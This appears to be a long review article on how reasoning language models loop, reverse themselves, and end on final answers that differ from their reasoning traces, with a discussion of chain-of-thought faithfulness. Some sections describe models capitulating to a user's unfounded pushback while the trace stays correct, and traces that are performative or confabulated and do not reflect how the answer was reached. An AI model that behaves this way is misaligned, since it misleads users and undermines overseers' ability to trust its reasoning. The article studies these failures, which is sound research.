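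A model can get stuck in the same way over a fact that it can't recall. Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, asked Google's Gemma 4 models for long factual lists, such as every episode of the television series *The Wire*. The 31-billion-parameter model fell into repetition in five of eight attempts at that list with thinking on, but never with thinking off. Switching off 1,062 of its neurons cut repetitive outputs with thinking on from 13 in 64 to none, though this was on the same prompts the researchers had used to choose the neurons.

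But when they allowed the model 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, many of the failures turned into endless self-correction without word-for-word repetition. In one trace, the model spent thousands of tokens on the title of a single episode and wrote, "I am looping." Lazaridis and colleagues think the likely reason is that the model hasn't learned the title, and suppressing repetition can't supply it, though their experiments don't prove this. They also tried to switch off self-correction in the 26-billion-parameter model. That removed some late loops but caused failures on prompts that had worked before, perhaps because ordinary checking depends on the same components.

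### Loops that feed themselves

Reversals can also turn into a loop. In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) collected 700 tasks that tend to trap models in loops, including long divisions, logical paradoxes and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. They counted numerical loops, in which digits repeat, separately from statement loops, in which sentences repeat.

| Model | Reasoning model? | Numerical loops | Statement loops |
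|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-base | No | 20.6% | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | 18.9% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3-14B-base | No | 20.6% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | Yes | 22.0% | 5.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | No | 24.8% | 0.6% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Yes | 14.0% | 36.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1, thinking off | – | 6.7% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1, thinking on | – | 4.4% | 0.3% |

All kinds of models repeat digits, but repeated sentences, or statement loops, occur mainly in reasoning models. These rates come from tasks chosen to cause loops, whereas on AIME 2025, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B had a statement loop in only 3.3% of cases.

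A statement loop starts before the wording repeats. Duan and colleagues sorted the sentences of looping traces into 200 groups by the model's internal activations. The traces began to cycle through the same groups while the wording still differed. Just before the verbatim repetition, words like "But" and "Wait" became unusually frequent. Then the most recent text took up more and more of the model's attention, and each repetition made another more likely.

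Duan and colleagues conclude that the model's concentration on words like "But" and "Wait" causes it to loop. Their comparison of 50 looping and 50 normal samples can't establish that, because a stuck model will write those words more often whether or not they contribute to the loop. The early signs do have some predictive value. A monitor trained on the activations caught 64% to 76% of loops before the repetition began, depending on the model, but also raised a false alarm on 24% to 34% of normal traces.

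Why would a stuck model go back instead of forward? Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, offer a simple explanation. Imagine a model that learns from a teacher's traces. At a certain point, the teacher takes the correct next step with probability $1-p$ and goes back to an earlier point with probability $p$. Going back is easy to imitate. The correct next step depends on the problem, and if the student can't tell it apart from $n-1$ other possible steps, it spreads the probability evenly:

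$$P(\text{go back}) = p \qquad P(\text{each possible step}) = \frac{1-p}{n}$$

With $p = 0.3$ and $n = 5$, each of the five forward steps has probability 0.14, while going back has probability 0.3. Going back is therefore the single most likely action, even though the teacher went forward 70% of the time, and at temperature 0 the student goes back every time. In a reasoning trace, going back might mean writing "Wait, let me re-read the question."

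Pipis and colleagues trained a small model on a path-finding task with these numbers. At temperature 0, it went back and forth between the start and the first junction, and reached the goal in only 5.5% of cases. Choosing a path at random would have reached it in 20%. Results from real models are consistent with this. On AIME problems at temperature 0, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses, while QwQ-32B, whose traces it was trained on, looped in 4%. The smaller model also looped more often on hard problems (51%) than on easy ones (13%).

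A loop can strengthen itself once it starts. When one in a thousand training examples was a looping trace, the path-finding model behaved normally at first, but after it had looped a few times, the probability of going back again rose towards 1. Answer thrashing could persist for a similar reason, since every "48" in the trace is another example for the model to copy, but Anthropic's cards include no test of this.

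Pipis and colleagues found that larger models in a family loop less, while Duan and colleagues report no clear relationship between size and looping. In the Duan figures, statement loops fell from 10.4% to 5.4% to 4.3% in Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, but numerical loops became more common, which hides the trend in the totals.

### When two answers are almost equally likely

A model might also swing between two answers because neither has a clear lead. Suppose that each time it states an answer, it picks A with probability $p$ and B with probability $1-p$, regardless of what it picked before. Then the chance that two neighbouring statements differ is

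$$P(\text{change}) = 2p(1-p)$$

This probability is 50% when the two answers are equally likely and 18% when one has a probability of 0.9. Real statements aren't independent, because the model generates each one with the earlier ones in its context, but the formula shows why close candidates and random sampling together would produce frequent swings.

There is little direct evidence from real traces. The closest is another path-finding experiment by Pipis and colleagues, in which the paths in the training data took each of five branches with equal probability. The trained model came close to the ideal 20% per branch but had slight preferences that persisted. It ranked the same branch first on 80% of consecutive returns to the junction. It also ranked the same branch second 60% of the time, even though it never took that branch at temperature 0, so it was not just copying its own earlier choice.

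At temperature 0, these tiny preferences made the model take the preferred branch about 12 times per trace, and it found the goal in only 44% of cases. With some randomness in the sampling, it found the goal about 99% of the time. A near-tie can therefore make a model return repeatedly to the same wrong option instead of alternating between two. Pipis and colleagues saw a similar pattern in OpenThinker3-1.5B on a problem about eight-digit numbers divisible by 22. The model made a mistake, reached a contradiction, started again, and made the same mistake several more times.

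Changing the training data removed the problem in the path-finding task. When the example traces slightly favoured untried branches, the model stopped revisiting branches at temperature 0 and always reached the goal.

### Where "wait" comes from

A habit of writing "Wait" after a result is enough to cause many reversals, even without a conflict or near-tie. The habit seems to begin in pretraining, when a model learns to predict large amounts of human text, including text in which people correct themselves. In a pilot study, SEA AI Lab found reflective phrases in the output of base models, which have only been pretrained. But the habit must be weak at that stage, judging by how rarely the Qwen3 base models fell into statement loops.

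Imitating reasoning traces makes this tendency much stronger. Tsui counted many correction words in such traces, and a model that learns from them will write those words too. Imitation may even be enough to cause the loops. Microsoft trained Phi-4-reasoning on example traces, then added a round of reinforcement learning to make Phi-4-reasoning-plus. Their statement loop rates in the Duan study are close, at 13.4% and 12.0%, and Pipis and colleagues also found that the reinforcement learning made little difference.

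Reinforcement learning with GRPO can also strengthen the habit of reflection by rewarding pointless reflections that appear alongside useful ones. Suppose 4 of 16 attempts at a hard problem succeed, and all four contain a "Wait" that led to a real correction. Each successful attempt gets an advantage of about 1.73, which also reinforces any pointless "Wait" in the same attempt. On an easy problem where all 16 attempts succeed, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is 0 and training doesn't penalize a pointless "Wait". This may partly explain why Kang and colleagues found more reflection on easy problems than on hard ones.

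The way training assigns credit affects how often a model points out a contradiction and then resolves it. Lee and colleagues found 0.92 such cases per correct trace after training with DASH, which judges each part of a trace by the answer it leads to, and 0.47 after training with plain GRPO.

### Which cause fits which reversal?

Each cause should leave a different pattern. The signs in the last column follow from the mechanisms and are not established tests.

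| Cause | Reversal it could explain | What would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Memorized answer or sequence | The working gives one answer, and the model keeps writing another | It stops when someone changes the numbers or names in the problem |
| Missing token or fact | A series of different wrong answers, each rejected | Every fresh attempt fails too |
| Nearly equal candidates | The answer moves from A to B and back | Separate runs end on A about as often as on B |
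| Self-reinforcing loop | The same doubt returns in the same words | It becomes rarer at a higher temperature |
| Habit of reflection | A false alarm, then a return to the first answer | The forced answer never changes |

Several causes can act at once. A model might write "Wait" out of habit, find two plausible answers, and then get stuck switching between them.

Answer thrashing is the most dramatic of these patterns, but it is too rare to explain ordinary wavering. In the small models that researchers have measured, answer switches and visible reasoning shifts are both at least a hundred times as common as thrashing is in Anthropic's training transcripts. The models and measures differ, but the gap is far too large for that to change the conclusion. Thrashing also requires a memorized sequence, and when a user brings a new problem, the model usually has no stored answer to compete with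 its calculation.

Milder conflicts between memory and calculation may be more common than thrashing. If a model writes a memorized 48, corrects it to 24 on the first attempt and moves on, the trace looks like any other correction. Anthropic's estimate covers only episodes in which the model repeatedly tries and fails.

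## Can the reasoning conclude one thing and the final answer say another?

Yes, the two can differ. In the triangle problem from Claude's training, the working gave 24 and the submitted answer was 48. The mismatch probably came from a memorized answer. A model rarely has one for a new question, but its trace and answer can still differ because nothing in its design forces them to agree. When the model writes the answer, its input contains the user's messages as well as the trace.

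In *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) repeatedly challenged correct answers from open models and checked whether the reasoning trace and the final answer changed together.

### Eight challenges to a correct answer

The questions came from three benchmarks, 700 from each: MT-Consistency (general knowledge, four options), MMLU-Pro (up to ten options) and GSM8K (school word problems with numeric answers). Every conversation has nine rounds. The model answers the question in the first round, and in each of the other eight the user challenges the answer and repeats the question without giving new evidence.

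The eight challenges are short. In two, the user expresses doubt, for example by asking "Are you sure?" In one, the user calls the response stupid, and in another complains of feeling misled. Two more have the user claim that most people disagree, or claim to be an expert. In the remaining two, the user names a wrong answer, once as a question and once as if agreeing with the model. The researchers shuffled the order of the challenges for each question and kept the whole conversation in the input.

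In every round, they recorded whether the trace's conclusion was correct and whether the final answer was correct. A judge (another copy of Qwen3-32B) read the trace without seeing the question and named the option the trace settled on, if any.

| | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Trace right | Both right | Mismatch |
| Trace wrong | Mismatch | Both wrong |

The paper focuses on the mismatch in the top row, which it calls unfaithful capitulation. The mismatch in the bottom row, where the answer is better than the trace, also matters.

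One of the questions asks where tonsillar tissue is commonly found. The correct option, C, is the space between two folds at the back of the mouth, and option D is "at all three sites". After the user asks "Are you sure?" once, Qwen3-32B goes through the question again in its trace and ends on C, but its final answer is D. The end of the trace contains no doubt about C, and the user had not suggested D.

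### A larger share of fewer flips

For their main result, Li, Krishnan and Padman took questions that the model first answered correctly and later got wrong. They checked whether the trace was still right when the model gave its first wrong answer (the flip). On MT-Consistency, the trace was still right in 50.7% of flips when Qwen3-32B was thinking, and in 12.8% when thinking was switched off. They conclude that reasoning causes the gap between trace and answer.

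Those figures are shares of flips, however, and thinking also made flips much rarer. To find how often a mismatch happens at all, the two have to be multiplied:

$$P(\text{flip with a right trace}) = P(\text{flip}) \times P(\text{trace right} \mid \text{flip})$$

The last two columns below come from this calculation.

| Benchmark | Thinking | Flips | Trace right, share of flips | Flip with a right trace | All other flips |
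|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Consistency | On | 12.0% | 50.7% | 6.1% | 5.9% |
| MT-Consistency | Off | 30.1% | 12.8% | 3.9% | 26.2% |
| MMLU-Pro | On | 17.5% | 50.0% | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| MMLU-Pro | Off | 37.1% | 14.6% | 5.4% | 31.7% |
| MT-Consistency, options removed | On | 25.4% | 55.1% | 14.0% | 11.4% |
| GSM8K | On | 4.3% | 32.0% | 1.4% | 2.9% |

On MT-Consistency, turning thinking on raised mismatches at the first flip from about 4% of questions (23) to about 6% (34), a difference that chance could produce. The other first flips, in most of which the reasoning also switched answers, fell from 26% to 6%. So the share of first flips that were mismatches quadrupled mainly because thinking prevented most of the others. A user who switches thinking off to avoid mismatches would get slightly fewer of them but many more wrong answers.

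The MMLU-Pro rates are less reliable. The paper counts 40 first flips with thinking on, which at a rate of 17.5% implies about 230 questions, not 700. Either many questions dropped out, or many flips had traces without a clear conclusion. In the second case, the true mismatch rate would be lower than the table's.

The comparison is also imperfect. When thinking is off, there is no separate trace, so the judge presumably reads whatever working the model includes in its answer. A model has less opportunity to argue for C and then state D when the argument and the answer are in the same short text.

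Li, Krishnan and Padman offer a similar explanation for GSM8K, where the answer is the last number in the calculation. That figure is based on only 25 flips. They also tested five sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and the share was 14 to 67 percentage points higher with thinking at every size. Those runs used a fixed order of challenges and a different judge, and Qwen3-32B's share was 69%, so the 50% in the main result isn't a fixed property of the model.

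In another model, gpt-oss-20b, the trace was still right in 12 of 14 flips on MT-Consistency and 9 of 17 on MMLU-Pro. The figures were 4 of 21 and 2 of 9 for Gemma-4-31B, which reasoned inside its answer because the researchers had disabled its thinking mode. This fits the idea that a separate trace makes mismatches a larger share of flips, but the samples are tiny and the models differ in many other ways.

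To check whether the mismatches were errors by the judge, GPT-4o reread 100 of the mismatched traces. It named the same option as the first judge in 86, found no clear conclusion in 13 and named another option in one, so most of these traces probably favour the correct option. But both judges saw the same text, cut to 6,000 characters, so neither could see a late change in the conclusion if the cut removed the end of a long trace. The audit also didn't cover the grading of the final answers, and a right answer that was marked wrong would look like a mismatch.

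### Was the right letter already in place?

Li, Krishnan and Padman wanted to find out where the wrong letter comes from. They took Qwen3-32B's text up to the end of the trace, added the opening of an answer, and recorded the model's probability for each answer letter at the answer slot, the position where the letter is due. This is forced answer completion at the end of the trace, except that it records probabilities instead of one answer.

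| Trace | Final answer | Cases | Correct letter ranked first | Mean probability of correct letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 200 | 98.0% | 0.96 |
| Right | Wrong | 80 | 83.8% | 0.82 |
| Wrong | Right | 197 | 1.5% | 0.05 |

Li, Krishnan and Padman describe this as a probe of 12,600 answers, but the result for their main kind of mismatch comes from 80. In 84% of those 80, the correct letter ranked first, but the model had written another. They infer that something overrides the correct letter between the slot and the written token. They propose attention to a wrong letter that the user named, because the harm was concentrated in the two challenges that name one, but they did not measure attention.

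It is hard to see where such an override could happen. If the user's wrong letter influenced the model at that point, it would already have changed the probabilities from which the software draws the answer letter.

The 80 cases were selected because their answers were wrong, which explains at least part of the 84%. Suppose a model gives the correct letter a probability of 0.95 in each of 1,000 answers, and the software samples each letter according to its probability. About 50 answers will be wrong, even though the correct letter ranked first in all of them. To show an override, the researchers would need to start from cases where the correct letter ranks first and show that the model writes a wrong letter more often than the probabilities predict.

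Random draws could easily produce enough mismatches. In the cases where everything went right, the correct letter had a mean probability of 0.96, so a wrong letter would come up about once in 25 answers, and 28% of questions would get at least one wrong letter in eight rounds. The observed mismatch rate at the first flip was about 6%. A lower sampling temperature would reduce the 28%, and at temperature 0 random draws would cause no mismatches.

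The text between the trace and the answer letter could also affect which letter the model gives. A model may write a few sentences there, perhaps about the user's objection, and each sentence changes the probabilities for what follows. A probe with a fixed opening leaves those sentences out. Li, Krishnan and Padman tried four openings, one of them in the model's own words, and the correct letter still ranked first in 84% to 91% of cases. The intervening text could still explain the mismatch if that opening used only the model's last phrase, but if it included everything the model had written before the letter, the random draw is almost the only explanation left.

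The paper gives too little attention to the bottom row of the table, where the trace was wrong and the answer right. In these cases the slot almost always favoured a wrong letter, so it mostly agreed with the trace in both kinds of mismatch. The probe measures which answer the trace leads to, which is not the same as what the model "really" knows.

*TrAC* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests the sampling explanation more directly, using mathematics problems. The researchers kept a model's finished trace, removed its answer, and added the words "The final answer is". The model then answered again, always taking the most likely token. With Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, the second answer matched the first 75% of the time when the first had been sampled with some randomness, and 77% of the time when it had not. So two answers from the same trace can differ even without random sampling, and the wording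 between trace and answer is then a likely reason.

Across six model configurations and five benchmarks, the two answers matched in 87.6% of correct responses but only 24.7% of wrong ones. Many wrong answers are therefore not what the model would give if it answered again from the same trace. I would not count all of the other 75.3% as answers that contradict the reasoning, because an unfinished trace has no conclusion to contradict. Some traces may have been unfinished, since Qwen3-8B solved only 72% of the MATH-500 problems, which is low for a reasoning model.

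### Why copying the trace's answer made things worse

If the trace is right and the answer is wrong, an obvious fix is to make the answer match the trace. Li, Krishnan and Padman tried this. Whenever the judge found that the two didn't match, they had the model rewrite its answer, anchored to the option it had reached in the trace.

| Benchmark | Repairs that fixed a wrong answer | Repairs that spoiled a right one | Change in accuracy | Change in flip rate |
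|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Consistency | 13% | 56% | −2.6 points | +11.2 points |
| MMLU-Pro | 19% | 35% | −1.7 points | +9.3 points |

On GSM8K, where mismatches were rare, the repair changed almost nothing.

Their explanation is that a trace written under pressure mentions both the user's wrong option and the correct one, and the new answer gives the wrong one about as often as the correct one. They rule out the possibility that the repair was triggered in the wrong places, because the audit showed that the judge reads traces accurately.

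But when a repair makes a right answer wrong, the trace must have been wrong, because it disagreed with the right answer. On MT-Consistency, this must have been true of at least 56% of the repairs, unless the repaired and unrepaired conversations had already diverged. The judge can therefore read a trace perfectly and still send the model to a wrong conclusion. A disagreement between trace and answer suggests a problem, but it doesn't show which of the two to believe.

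### Most answers repeat the trace's conclusion

Answers normally follow the trace, even when they shouldn't, so mismatches stand out. In *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence*, Li, Shi and Li (2026) took factual questions and passages that contained the answers, then changed the answers in the passages. For example, they gave the comedian Jimmy Fallon a different birthplace. They had models write a trace from the changed passages, then restored the original passages, kept the outdated trace, and asked for a final answer.

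The result depended on where the trace appeared. In one version, the model answered straight after the trace, as it normally does. In the other, it got a new request with thinking off, in which the user's message contained the question, the trace and then the passages. The table shows how often the answer followed the restored passages on HotpotQA, one of the two benchmarks.

| Model | Answer straight after the trace | Answer in a separate request |
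|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 24.0% | 78.0% |
| Gemma4-E4B | 13.6% | 74.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 14.1% | 60.1% |

When the answer came straight after the trace, every model tested this way repeated the outdated conclusion in 66% to 87% of cases. Larger models did so only slightly less often. In two of the three models, most of the difference between the two versions was due to whether the trace or the evidence came last.

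The last line of the trace matters most. For Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B, keeping only that line lowered accuracy by at most 2 points compared with the full trace, while removing it lowered accuracy by 3 to 9 points. In another test, Li, Shi and Li replaced the correct answer in the trace with the title of an irrelevant passage. Depending on the size of the Qwen3 model, 40% to 64% of previously correct answers became wrong, although the full evidence was still there.

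This makes the tonsil case look unusual, since its trace explicitly ended on C just before the model answered D. It also shows why a trace can be a poor defence against errors, because if its last line is wrong, the answer will usually be wrong too.

### One altered digit

A stated result can even influence the final answer more than the correct steps that lead to it. In *Process or Result?*, Cui, Hooi and colleagues (2025) had DeepSeek-R1 multiply 38,697,082 by 4,133,991, which it did correctly. They changed one digit of the product in its trace, from 159,973,388,714,262 to 159,973,389,714,262, and gave the model the question again with the altered trace, which they labelled as its previous thinking.

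R1 worked through the multiplication again. It listed the partial sums correctly up to the last addition:

$$159{,}973{,}350{,}017{,}180 + 38{,}697{,}082 = 159{,}973{,}388{,}714{,}262$$

But it wrote the altered product, which was a million too high, on the right-hand side and gave that as its final answer. The method had no errors before the last line.

Cui and colleagues scored each attempt by how many of the altered digits the model copied:

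$$r = \frac{D_T}{2D_T - D_C}$$

Here $D_T$ is the number of altered digits and $D_C$ is the number that the model copied. With one altered digit, $r$ is 1 if the model copies it and 0.5 if it doesn't. On word problems, R1, Kimi k1.5 and Doubao averaged 1.00, so they copied the digit every time. OpenAI's o1 averaged 0.67, so it copied the digit in about one case in three. o3-mini averaged 0.50, so it never copied the digit.

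The test used only six word problems, and R1 stopped without an answer on some of them. All of these models date from early 2025 or before. The altered trace was also part of the user's message, so the test measures how far a model relies on a result supplied by someone else. Models detected bigger alterations more easily. In one example, a model detected a $3,000 difference between two totals and corrected the error.

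Models also make mistakes at the last step without any tampering. In *EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, most of Claude Sonnet 5's wrong answers followed derivations that had reached every intermediate quantity in the reference solution. Some of these may be slips, such as a wrong final calculation, rather than cases where the answer differed from the result of the derivation.

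A correct answer can also follow invalid reasoning. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) checked the traces of a model trained on artificial school mathematics problems. The share of correct answers with an invalid trace rose as the problems got harder, from 0.5% at a depth of 15 operations to 7.5% at 20 and 31.6% at 23.

### Mismatches that no user provoked

Ovalle, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *Beg to Differ*, looked for mismatches in ordinary multiple-choice questions in six languages. They removed the final answer from each response, translated the reasoning into English if necessary, and had a language model pick the option that the reasoning supported. If it picked a different option or found the reasoning inconclusive, the response counted as inconsistent. Qwen3-32B, the model from the tonsil example, was the only model they tested both with thinking off and with thinking on:

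| Language | All answers, thinking off | All answers, thinking on | Wrong answers, thinking off | Wrong answers, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2.2% | 0.9% | 8.9% | 3.4% |
| Spanish | 2.3% | 1.7% | 8.7% | 8.1% |
| Ukrainian | 2.3% | 2.4% | 9.0% | 9.0% |
| Arabic | 4.0% | 3.2% | 14.9% | 13.3% |
| Hindi | 4.4% | 3.2% | 16.9% | 11.6% |
| Korean | 9.8% | 8.5% | 18.8% | 18.0% |

When no user pushed back, thinking made inconsistencies slightly rarer in five of the six languages. Inconsistencies were several times as common among wrong answers as among all answers, much as in the study by Yu and colleagues.

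The paper stresses that languages in non-Latin scripts did at least twice as badly as those in Latin script. Korean accounts for much of this gap, and Ukrainian, which uses Cyrillic, did about as well as Spanish. Translation may also have added errors. The bigger problem is that the automatic judge agreed with human readers on which answer was supported in only 15 of 24 test cases, so rates of 1% or 2% can't be trusted. The large gap between English and Korean may well be real.

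The *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025) describes a stranger example, a riddle about a fruit and an animal whose names differ by an upside-down first letter. Gemini 2.5 Flash's displayed reasoning repeatedly settled on "Mango" and "Walrus", but its final answer contained "Worm", which appeared nowhere in that reasoning. Neither answer is correct. Google displays a summary of the reasoning, so "Worm" may have appeared in the hidden trace.

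### When the reasoning contains no calculation

Sometimes the visible reasoning never works out the answer, so there is no conclusion for the final answer to contradict. In *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, Dai and Fan (2026) asked 205 models to count identical items in a row. Most lost count, at a median of 50 items. The researchers then read all 697 wrong traces in a sample from models with reasoning on. In 434 of them (62%), the number in the answer could not be derived from the visible reasoning.

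The 434 include traces that contradict their answer, but also some that broke off early, some that describe a method without carrying it out, and some that start from a number and then "confirm" it, so 62% is not the mismatch rate. For some providers, the text was a summary of a hidden trace. A separate classification sorted all 697 by type of failure. Its closest category to a trace-answer mismatch contains 55 cases in which the model computed a number that did not appear in the final answer.

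A final answer can also be correct when the written reasoning doesn't lead to it. One model had to count 198 items, abandoned its tally at 93, and wrote that it would "settle on 198". Of 80 correct answers to counts beyond a model's usual limit, 30 came without any actual counting in the trace. In such cases, the number must have come from computation that the trace doesn't show, or from a lucky guess.

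Dai and Fan also checked whether errors arise while the model writes out its answer. Gemini 3.7 Flash's counts were often exactly 100 too low, so they asked for the same counts in words and as separated digits. The error persisted, with 32 of 47 wrong answers 100 too low in ordinary digits, 31 of 62 in words and 42 of 58 in separated digits. This model had dropped the hundred before it wrote the final answer, possibly in its reasoning.

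### Similar reasoning, opposite answers

Researchers can also look for a loose connection between reasoning and final answer by comparing two responses to the same question. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, gave eight models a document with a false claim about a person or work. In one version, the user presented the document as a source after the model had answered. In the other, the prompt included an instruction to rely on the model's own knowledge and a warning that the document might contain errors. In 71 cases, a model accepted the claim in one version and rejected it in the other.

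The reasoning in these pairs with opposite answers was nearly as similar as in pairs with the same answer. On a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, the opposite-answer pairs scored 0.784 and the same-answer pairs 0.817, while reasoning about unrelated questions scored 0.140. One pair concerns Tsutomu Seki, who was described in the document as a politician. Claude Sonnet 4.6 described him both times as a Japanese astronomer who discovered a comet and taught guitar, but it accepted "politician" one time and rejected it the other.

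This is weaker evidence of a mismatch than it looks. When Claude accepted the claim, it added that there might be another Tsutomu Seki who was a politician. That sentence supports the answer but barely affects a similarity score for the whole text. Before comparing the texts, Jeripity Venkata removed phrases such as "the document says", though models often use these phrases to explain which source they accept. The two prompts also contained different requests, so different answers weren't necessarily inconsistent.

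GPT-4o was the only model whose reasoning clearly changed along with its answer, based on 12 pairs. The other models had between 3 and 13 pairs each, too few to show that their reasoning didn't change.

An older form of the problem is easier to recognize. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) asked models pairs of reversed questions, such as whether one place is south of another and then whether the second is south of the first. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model from 2024, sometimes gave the same reasoning for both questions but also the same yes or no, when the answers should have been opposite. Arcuschin and colleagues call this answer flipping. It was one of the rarer patterns among that model's contradictory pairs, which made up 6.5% of all its pairs. Contradictory pairs were far less common in the reasoning models they tested,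 at 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1, 0.14% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short thinking budget.

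## Do the visible doubts affect the answer?

Some visible doubts affect the answer, mostly on problems that take several steps to solve, but many others leave it unchanged. A trace can also omit whatever decided the answer. Researchers discuss both problems in terms of faithfulness. A trace is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model arrived at its answer.

Suppose a user asks for 17 × 24 and mentions that a colleague got 398. The model works out 408, writes "Wait, I've made a mistake", and answers 398. We can ask whether the model would have answered 398 without the "Wait", and whether the trace leaves out an influence, such as the colleague's figure. These questions need different experiments, and the answer to one doesn't determine the answer to the other.

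Faithfulness differs from accuracy. In *RFEval* (2026), researchers inserted reasoning that argued for a wrong answer, so a model that followed it was faithful but wrong. After adjusting for differences between models and tasks, they found no detectable link between faithfulness and accuracy.

### Comparing the text with an internal signal

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, compared each written step with a signal from inside the model. They used the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to its intermediate activations and so shows which tokens the model favours at that point. After each step $t$, they read off the probability of the correct answer. If it is above 0.3, the model counts as committed ($c_t = 1$). If the correct answer has appeared anywhere in the trace so far, the text counts as having arrived ($m_t = 1$). Agreement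 is the share of the $T$ steps on which the two match:

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}[\,c_t = m_t\,]$$

Across nine open models and seven benchmarks, agreement averaged 61.9%. Li and colleagues sorted the mismatches into five types, which overlap:

| Type | Definition | Share of mismatches |
|---|---|---|
| Confabulated step | Signal and text disagree, and the signal changes by less than 0.02 | 58.0% |
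| Hidden reasoning | The signal jumps between neighbouring steps, with no change in the text's answer | 19.9% |
| Contradictory state | Signal and text disagree with high confidence | 15.5% |
| Silent error correction | They disagree for a while and then agree again, with no written revision | 5.2% |
| Premature convergence | The signal reaches the answer at least two steps before the text | 1.4% |

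Confabulated steps made up from 37.4% of mismatches in the 32-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 to 75.4% in Qwen3.5-9B. This range excludes Gemma 3 27B, whose design compresses its probabilities so much that all 5,880 of its mismatches were classified as confabulated.

In one example, a 14-billion-parameter model had to say which of five runners was fastest on average. The correct answer had a probability of 0.97 after the first step, but the model went on calculating speeds for ten more steps. This is performative reasoning, which is text that reads like working out an answer but is written when the model already strongly favours one.

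But a step can count as confabulated even when the signal is not high. If a trace mentions the correct option early while the model still favours another, the steps that follow can qualify too. About 85% of confabulated steps came from traces in which the signal did not lead the text by two or more steps. Few confabulated steps could therefore belong to a long stretch of writing after a hidden decision, unless the correct answer never appears in the text.

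The measure can also barely detect false alarms. In the constructed 17 × 24 trace, 408 appears in the first sentence, so the measure treats the text as having reached that answer from then on, even while the text gives 398. If the signal for 408 stays high, every step counts as agreement. The 58% figure is therefore weak evidence about visible doubts, most of which come after the first candidate answer.

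### Overwriting a step

To test whether confabulated steps affect the answer, Li and colleagues overwrote one such step with text of the same length from another question's trace and left the rest of the trace unchanged. Over 1,733 traces, accuracy fell by 0.2 percentage points, which is within the range of chance. It fell by 2.0 points when they overwrote a neighbouring step instead, and by 2.1 when they overwrote a random one.

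So confabulated steps mattered less than other steps, but no single step mattered much. A model that can still read the rest of the trace can usually make up for one garbled sentence. The average also combines large effects in opposite directions. Overwriting a confabulated step raised accuracy by 9.7 points on a task about tracking swapped objects and lowered it by 8.8 points on PrOntoQA's logic puzzles.

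In a second test, they cut the trace at a confabulated step and forced the model to answer. Accuracy was 7.8 points higher than after a cut at a random step, which they take as evidence that the text after the cut was empty. I don't find this convincing, because in each trace they had picked the confabulated step at which the correct answer was most probable. Cutting there should give high accuracy whether or not the later text is empty. Accuracy was 2.8 points higher than after a cut one or two steps away, and on MATH-500 and GPQA-Diamond there was no such advantage.

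In a smaller experiment in the same paper, Li and colleagues did insert a visible doubt. They added "Wait, let me verify each step..." to finished traces and let the models continue, on 40 questions per benchmark. Qwen3.5-9B gained 20 points on average, and the 32-billion-parameter R1 model gained 9.6. Some of the improvement probably comes from fixing badly formatted answers, since Llama 3.1-8B went from 0% to 40% on GPQA-Diamond, where guessing among four options would score about 25%. On PrOntoQA, Llama fell from 87.5% to 65.0%, so an inserted doubt can also lower accuracy.

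### A score for every step

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, measured how much each sentence of a trace affects the answer. They change the numbers in a sentence by up to 3, force an answer right after it, and see how far the model's confidence in its original answer moves. They do this twice, once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered too. The True-Thinking Score is the average of the two effects:

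$$\text{TTS}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\big|P_{\text{intact}}(s) - P_{\text{intact}}(s')\big| + \big|P_{\text{altered}}(s) - P_{\text{altered}}(s')\big|\Big)$$

Here $s$ is the original sentence, $s'$ is the changed one, and $P$ is the probability of the original answer.

The second part is needed because a model may use a correct check even when the check is redundant. Suppose the check is "40 + 68 is 108, and 300 + 108 is 408", with invented probabilities. If the earlier working already gives 408, garbling the check might lower the probability of 408 only from 0.99 to 0.98. If the earlier working is altered to lead to 406, a model that follows the check might give 408 a probability of 0.60 with the check intact and 0.02 with it garbled. The score is the average of the two drops, (0.01 + 0.58) / 2, or about 0.3. If the model ignores the check in both cases, the score is close to 0.

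Zhao and colleagues describe steps with very little effect as "decorative". On the MATH benchmark, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B scored 0.005 or less. The figure was about 35% for Kimi-K2.6, which has around a trillion parameters, and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. High scores were rare. In a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, 6.4% of steps on AIME problems scored above 0.3.

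Most of the low-scoring steps were calculations, but some were doubts. In one trace, a model found that the side of an octagon was 4.14 inches. It then wrote "Wait, but let me compute", repeated the calculation with more decimals and got 4.14 again. Every sentence of this check scored below 0.005.

The score measures a sentence's effect on an answer forced immediately after it, and misses any effect on what the model would have written next. This weakness matters a lot for doubts. "Wait, I've made a major mistake" contains no numbers, so the test deletes it and asks for the answer, which may not change at that point. But the sentence's main effect would be to start a new round of checking, and Tsui's experiments with planted errors showed how strong that effect can be. The same weakness may partly explain why later steps tend to score higher, since an early step can be essential long before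 the model is able to give the answer.

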